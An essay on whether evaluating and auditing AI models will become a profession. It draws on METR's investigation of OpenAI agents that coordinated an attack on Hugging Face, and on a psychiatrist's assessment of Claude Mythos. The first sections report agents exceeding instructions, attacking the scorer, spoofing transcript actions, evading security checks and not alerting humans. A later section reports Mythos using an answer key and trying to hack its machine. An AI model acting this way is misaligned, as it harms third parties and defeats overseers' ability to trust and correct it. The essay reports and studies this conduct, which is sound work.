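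### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agents organised themselves into a hierarchy in which one assigned jobs to others.

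OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

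To check whether the records were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, although many transcripts had small gaps. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had also tampered with the evidence by disguising one action as another. For example, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out having missed better disguises.

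No team could have read all the transcripts in six days. If an average transcript had three million tokens, or a little over two million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read one and about 100 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which used about $400,000 worth of free credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

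To find out why agents joined the attack, the researchers took 100 that had joined around the busiest hour and used the analysing model to label every motive it found in each transcript.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
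| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the system they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer is the program that marked the agents' work. The agents averaged almost four motives each, so the counts don't show which mattered most. When the analysing model had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. It warned that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

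This conclusion explains behaviour that otherwise looks pointless. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for it. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the attack can be explained by what the agents wrongly expected, but not by how the test worked alone. Folk psychology works well here, whether or not the agents had beliefs in the way people do.

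The agents usually knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it. A search of all the transcripts found ten possible cases of an agent considering alerting a human. Only three to six were real, and none of those agents alerted anyone. Agents often tried to get past automatic security checks, but the investigators found little reasoning about hiding from people. METR (2026) rates such incidents on two scales, overreach and deceptiveness, and this one would presumably score higher on overreach.

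### What the investigators could not establish

The evidence about motives came mainly from chains of thought, which often leave out things that influenced the model. One OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations, so an agent that called its help for the others "altruistic" may have been following a habit from training. An obvious test would be to run the same agents again, tell some of them that no one will read their transcripts, and see whether they still join. But METR couldn't use the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore had to rely on documents.

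GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, but it was a poor choice because it also made up about 5 per cent of the agents being investigated and often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given malicious code a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of Sol then wrote that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. METR didn't catch its AI analysts lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, readers asked why METR hadn't used models from another company, which would at least have been a useful check.

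OpenAI and METR had also agreed in advance on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called for investigations into this kind of cause only the day before that agreement.

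OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from chains of thought. METR says OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those the report mentions. METR also admits that it made some editorial decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. One LessWrong reader argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. That seems a fair criticism of the terms but too harsh on the findings, which rest on far more evidence than the public would otherwise have had.

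### A psychiatrist's 20 hours with Claude

A few months earlier, Anthropic had tried a very different method, asking an outside psychiatrist to assess an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It described the results in the model's system card in April 2026. The psychiatrist held half-hour sessions three or four times a week, for about 20 hours in total. Each block contained four to six hours of sessions, and Claude could remember earlier sessions in the same block but nothing from previous blocks.

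The psychiatrist used a psychodynamic approach, which looks for unconscious patterns and emotional conflicts behind a person's behaviour. Patients in this therapy say whatever comes to mind, even if it is rude or makes no sense. Anthropic thought the approach might work because Claude has many human-like psychological tendencies, though it didn't take the results as evidence that the underlying processes are the same as in people. It also had a practical interest in distress, which it considers a possible cause of misbehaviour.

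The psychiatrist found that Claude had a "relatively healthy neurotic organization", with good impulse control and a clear sense of what was real, and saw no sign of psychosis or unethical behaviour. Claude's main concerns were being alone and discontinuous, being unsure who it was, and feeling that it had to perform to earn its worth. It paid extremely close attention to the psychiatrist's every word.

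The psychiatrist also wrote 400 emotionally charged prompts to provoke eight psychological defences, such as denial and projection, and 75 control prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers using a clinical guide and found a defence in 2 per cent of Mythos's answers, 4 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's and 15 per cent of Claude Opus 4's. If these are shares of the 400, that is about eight defensive answers from Mythos, 16 from Opus 4.6 and 60 from Opus 4. The difference between eight and 16 could be chance, but the improvement since Opus 4 clearly isn't. However, the scores rely on one Claude model to grade others, much as METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol.

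### Is the patient only a character?

A critic could object that the psychiatrist assessed a character that Anthropic had trained the model to play. The same network could play another character, such as a pirate, and a psychiatrist who spent 20 hours with that character would write a different report. Anthropic partly accepts this objection, since it says its assessment focuses on the Claude character.

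There is good evidence that some of what the psychiatrist found came from training. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a document it calls a constitution, which describes Claude's nature as uncertain. Eleos AI Research, a group that studies AI welfare, interviewed two versions of Mythos 259 times in total and found that its statements about itself closely matched that part of the constitution. When Anthropic searched for the training data behind Claude's frequent doubts about its own experience, it often found texts specifically about such doubts. So when Claude told the psychiatrist that it wasn't sure what it was, it may have been repeating what it had learned to say.

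The setting may have contributed too. The earlier experiments with therapy-style conversations showed that chatbots can seem anxious with a warm interviewer and calm with a neutral one. A second clinician with a different manner, working with fresh copies of Claude, could have shown which findings depended on the first. In *Whose Psychiatry Was Summoned?*, Fukui (2026) also responds as a clinical psychiatrist and suggests that today's psychiatry, practised by teams from several disciplines, could contribute to such assessments.

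The best reply to the objection is that users deal with the character, so an accurate description of it is useful even if the network could play others. Anthropic found that Mythos's views of its situation were more consistent across interviews than those of many earlier models, and that leading questions influenced it less. A stable character is easier to predict. These findings support the assessment as a description of behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence that Claude feels lonely.

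Even as a description of behaviour, the psychiatrist's assessment left out a lot. The psychiatrist saw nothing unethical, yet Anthropic's other tests caught Mythos using an answer key and trying to hack the computer it was running on. The psychiatrist may have seen a different version, but a conversation about feelings is also unlikely to reveal cheating at computer tasks. Eleos found a similar gap between words and actions. Mythos said it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones when it could.

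### Accident investigators and clinicians

METR's work resembles an air accident investigation, and one LessWrong reader said that OpenAI should grant the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets. The board can demand records and decides for itself what to investigate and publish. Airlines and manufacturers help with the facts, but they don't write its conclusions. METR had none of those powers. The transcripts did give it pages of each agent's reasoning, which crash investigators lack because a cockpit recorder captures only what pilots say aloud. However, crash investigators can often test a failed part or repeat a flight in a simulator. They also ask how the crew was trained, whereas METR's agreed questions didn't cover training.

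A clinician assessing a person would normally ask about their childhood, past illnesses and work, and might talk to their family. Claude Mythos has no ordinary life history, but Anthropic's other tests provided some of the information that relatives might give. The psychiatrist predicted that a fear of failure and a compulsive need to be useful would cause the model distress. In one test, a tool that Mythos needed returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to get an answer. Internal activity associated with desperation gradually rose, and the model eventually wrote and rewrote an apology. This fits the prediction, but Anthropic had seen similar reactions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the prediction may describe Claude models in general rather than the personality of Mythos.

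The two cases called for mostly different skills:

| Skill | METR's investigation | The psychiatrist's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing | Asking OpenAI's staff what had happened and how they had selected the records | Talking to Claude for 20 hours and noticing patterns |
| Specialist knowledge | Computer security, and how developers train and score agents | Personality, psychological defences and mental illness |
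| Research design | Sampling messages, defining motives, searching for missing or false records | Writing prompts that provoke a defence, and controls that don't |
| Checking an AI assistant | Catching errors in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis | Making sure Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied the scoring guide correctly |
| Negotiation | Agreeing with OpenAI on access, questions and redactions | Not described |

Checking an AI assistant may be the hardest of these to learn, because its mistakes can look like competent work. One of METR's analysing agents left a large amount of data out of a graph, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators, who study AI models for a living, took some time to notice the missing data.

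## Will this work become a profession?

Isaac Asimov gave this work a job title in 1941, when his story "Liar!" introduced Susan Calvin, a "robopsychologist" at a company that makes robots. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), she has to find one robot with weakened safety rules among 62 others that look identical. She stages an accident to see which robots will rush to save a man, but the one she is looking for rushes in with the rest. Researchers who worry about evaluation awareness have much the same problem, because a model that recognizes a test may behave as a safer model would. Like Calvin, many of these researchers work for the companies that make the systems they study.

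In a 2019 Nature paper, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed a science of "machine behaviour". They pointed out that the computer scientists who built AI systems also did most of the research on how those systems behaved. They wanted biologists, economists and psychologists to study machines too, somewhat as they study animals and people. The blog post *The LLM Psychologist* dates the term "LLM psychologist" to February 2023 and credits it to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI.

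A field of research doesn't have to become a profession, though. Nobody needs a licence to study beetles.

### What sociologists look for

In 1964 the sociologist Harold Wilensky compared 18 American occupations and found a typical order of events. People start doing the work full-time, someone sets up a training school, practitioners form an association, the state introduces licences, and the association adopts a formal code of ethics. The table applies this sequence to two older US professions and to the people who study AI models.

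| Step | Psychology | Accounting and auditing | Study of AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time work | 1880s | 19th century | Several hundred people by 2025 |
| University training | First American doctorate, 1878 | 1881 | Some courses, no standard degree |
| National association | 1892 | 1887 | A forum of evaluators |
| First licensing law | 1945 | 1896 | California's register of auditors, due by 2029 |
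| Code of ethics | 1953 | 1917 | None that binds everyone |

American accountants got their first licensing law nine years after forming a national association, while psychologists waited 53 years. One likely reason is that investors and lenders relied on accountants' signatures, while most early psychologists taught and did research. More psychologists began treating patients after the Second World War, when many veterans needed care and the government paid universities to train clinical psychologists. In 1977, Missouri became the last state to regulate psychologists. Psychologists who only do research at a university still generally don't need a licence.

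Andrew Abbott thought sociologists should pay less attention to such sequences and more to competition. In *The System of Professions* (1988), he describes how rival groups claim the same tasks, each with its own way of diagnosing and treating problems. In the early twentieth century, American clergymen, neurologists and psychiatrists all claimed to know what to do about ordinary unhappiness. A group wins by convincing employers, the public and eventually lawmakers of its claim.

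If a company's AI agent sent an employee a threatening email during a trial, an interpretability researcher would look for the pattern of activations behind the threat, and a psychiatrist might see a fear of failure. A security engineer would ask why the agent could send the email at all, and an auditor would ask whether the company had followed its own safety plan. All four could be right, but the company may want to pay only one of them. Some people are already arguing over who should be in charge. ITPro quotes Taimur Ijlal, who works in information security rather than psychology, as saying that psychologists should have the authority to set requirements for testing models' behaviour.

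### Titles, courses and standards

The field clearly passes Wilensky's first test, but its members don't share a job title. They call themselves interpretability researchers, evaluators, red-teamers, risk assessors or alignment scientists, and OpenAI employs a "frontier assurances lead". They don't share a training either. Applicants for a nursing job have studied roughly the same things, but a company advertising for an AI evaluator could reasonably hire a physicist, a hacker or a former neuroscientist.

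Most of the specialised training is short. MATS pairs newcomers with working researchers for about three months, and ARENA, a course in London, teaches interpretability and evaluation in about a month. Anthropic also runs a fellowship. Employers value these programmes, but nobody has to complete one. A stricter rule could keep out people like Chris Olah, who has no university degree but did as much as anyone to start the field.

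Researchers mostly present their work at general machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, which hold workshops on interpretability. The BlackboxNLP workshop has met since 2018. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes many of its main results on its own website, so the company decides what appears there.

Standards are also at an early stage. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the conditions evaluators work under, and Transluce plans to use it to document the terms of its work at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, and borrows many of its ideas from auditing in other high-stakes industries. These documents should make it easier to judge whether an evaluator was independent, but they don't show whether the evaluator was competent, which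 is the purpose of an exam or a licence.

### What the new laws require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits from 2028 for any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

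The Act gives little detail about who is qualified to be an auditor. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of such models. An accounting firm could presumably qualify by hiring a few researchers. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) noted two months later that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

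California did nearly the reverse by regulating auditors without requiring audits. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" there from January 2029 without registering with the state. Auditors must list any certifications they hold and describe their procedures, but the account mentions no exam. They can't audit their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited work at the client within the past 12 months. A second, voluntary tier gives some organisations a government credential. Developers still have a reason to use these auditors, because an audit can reduce their legal liability if their AI causes harm.

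Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two laws on 9 September 2026, and nine days later he ordered officials to move some deadlines up by about a year. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime before national and international standards were ready. The state does require audits in one area. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes another law Newsom signed that month, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to get independent child-safety audits. Child psychologists are clearly suited to some of that work.

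Courts may also create demand for this work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and what the state says are dozens of similar incidents. If the case goes to trial, both sides will want experts to explain why the agents behaved as they did, and a judge may have to decide who qualifies as an expert.

### Auditing a company, studying a model

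The annual Illinois audit examines whether a developer has obeyed the law, not what its model is like. Suppose a company promises to test each new model in 1,000 scenarios that tempt it to deceive people, and to delay the release if it does so in more than ten. The model deceives people in four, and the company releases it. An auditor can confirm from the records that the company kept its promise. But a researcher who reads the model's activations may find that it recognised 900 of the scenarios as tests, in which case the low count is weak evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary use. Another company might understand its model extremely well and still get a bad report for publishing a change to its safety plan after 40 days, when the limit is 30.

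Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that AI audits differ from familiar ones because they involve judgements about how safe a model is and whether precautions work. This may be right in practice, but the Act mentions only compliance and internal controls.

Still, one part of the Act depends on people who study models. Developers have to report certain incidents within 72 hours, including when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The law leaves the developer to judge whether the model deceived anyone or just made a mistake.

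Financial auditors also used to rely more on paperwork. In 1938 it came out that executives at McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets, including stock in warehouses that didn't exist. The auditors, Price Waterhouse, had checked the documents but hadn't inspected the stock, which the rules didn't then require. The American accounting profession soon began requiring auditors to observe stocktaking. AI auditors may likewise start by checking documents and be required to test the models only after a scandal.

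### What the companies have promised

For now, the money companies have promised could pay for more jobs than the law does. If ten developers qualify in Illinois and each audit takes ten people a full year, that is 100 jobs. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up independent evaluation, or $400 million a year between them. If half of that goes to computing and each job costs $500,000 a year, the rest would pay for 400 people. These staffing figures are guesses, but they suggest that the law alone won't support a large profession.

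Anthropic has given METR access close to an employee's, but this rests on a promise, which is easier to change than a law. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes this access as the top of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission but see less, and those in the bottom tier do limited reviews and need approval. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for the regulator, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them.

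OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project with no payment. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project with six people inside OpenAI, and also stresses the evaluators' right to explain publicly what they couldn't examine.

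Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two groups seem able to talk to its staff. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

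Evaluators had to negotiate for the freedom they have. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that in early October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports. The companies have reason to worry, because an evaluator who has worked inside one of them could carry its secrets to a rival. But information that would help a rival may also be evidence that a model is dangerous.

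Business ties are another concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Financial auditors have had similar conflicts of interest. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services to the company, which collapsed the next year after years of misleading accounts. Congress then banned auditors of listed companies from selling them most kinds of consulting. The Illinois rule against financial interests might rule out a partnership like Accenture's, but the Act doesn't define the term.

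### Reasons for doubt

The work may remain part of machine learning. Engineers have always had to find out why their products fail, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience for Goodfire's assessment of its training runs. Software engineering is a discouraging precedent for licensing. In 2013 the American body that sets engineers' licensing exams introduced one for software engineers. It dropped the exam in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it, because employers were happy to hire programmers without it.

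The reply is that someone who builds a model shouldn't be the only person who judges it, just as a company doesn't audit its own accounts. This is a good argument for independent evaluators, and lawmakers in two states have accepted it, but it doesn't show that evaluators need a different education from model builders. Evaluators may do the job better if they have built models themselves.

The work may instead split into several trades. The machine-learning engineer Max Yousif tells ITPro that many companies need the ability to test AI behaviour, but not necessarily a person with that job title. Measuring overconfidence requires statistics, while spotting a mistake in a hospital's records requires knowledge of hospitals. Doctors specialise too, but they all go to medical school first. People who study models could also share a basic training, learning how to design a control, tell when a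 model has detected a test, and check whether an explanation still holds after an intervention. This would benefit both an expert on hospital records and an expert on sparse autoencoders, though it is less clear whether employers would pay for it.

AI systems might also do most of the work. They already read transcripts for METR, and automated researchers have found better ways to reduce some known failures than people had. Supporters of a profession can answer that somebody has to be responsible for the result, and the Illinois Act requires a lead auditor to sign the report. But one person can sign many reports, so if AI does the reading and testing, the profession could consist of a few hundred people who are good at catching its mistakes. Their successors would be hard to train if beginners never read transcripts.

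The objection about access seems the most serious, since nobody can practise a profession if the client can refuse them access at any time. Early company auditors had a similar problem. In 1844 Parliament required many British companies to appoint auditors, who were often shareholders with no training. It dropped the requirement in 1856 and restored it in 1900, when it also gave auditors the right to see the company's books at all times. The law did not generally require auditors of public companies to have a recognised qualification until the late 1940s, decades after they gained that right.

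Illinois has moved faster and will give auditors a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, though the developer can require them to read the materials on its premises and can restrict their notes. This right covers only compliance audits, so a researcher who wants to know why a model lied still has to ask the company for access.

### What would settle it by 2031

Five years is too short for most professions to form, but it should be long enough to see which way this one is going.

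| Possible outcome | Evidence by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|
| AI auditing becomes a profession | Exams for individual auditors, audit laws in several states or from Congress, and a large developer that fails an audit and has to change something |
| Studying models becomes a profession of its own | Employers asking for the same qualification, and people leaving machine learning to get it |
| It stays part of machine learning | Job adverts that still ask mainly for experience in building models |
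| It splits into trades | Separate credentials for child safety, security and interpretability, with little shared training |
| AI does most of it | More audits every year, with fewer people working on each |
| Companies keep control of access | Evaluators still listing refused requests, and losing contracts after critical reports |

Several of these could happen together. Congress could also override the state laws, which would remove most of the legal demand unless Congress required audits of its own.

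A more direct test would be whether trained people reach the same verdict on the same model. Statisticians measure agreement between two examiners with

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two evaluators separately examine 100 models, half of which have a planted fault, and each judges 50 to be faulty. They would agree on about 50 models by chance. If they agree on 90, κ is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8, which is very good. If they agree on 60, κ is 0.2, and a client has little basis other than price for choosing between evaluators.

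Experts in human minds don't always agree with each other. In a 2026 Stanford study mentioned by ITPro, three certified psychiatrists agreed little when they rated AI-generated mental health responses, especially ones about suicide and self-harm. When American psychiatrists tested a new diagnostic manual before its publication in 2013, their agreement (κ) was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression. Psychiatry is a profession anyway, so poor agreement wouldn't stop the study of AI from becoming one. But people who study AI could hold themselves to a higher standard, because researchers who plant a fault in a model know the right answer, and an exam could give every candidate the same 100 models.

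Auditing AI companies seems likely to become a regulated occupation by 2031, if the Illinois law survives. Studying the models themselves will more likely resemble research psychology, with a shared literature, its own conferences and no licence. That would change if companies began to sell AI systems by citing an evaluator's personal judgement that a model was honest, because buyers would then want to know how reliable that judgement was.
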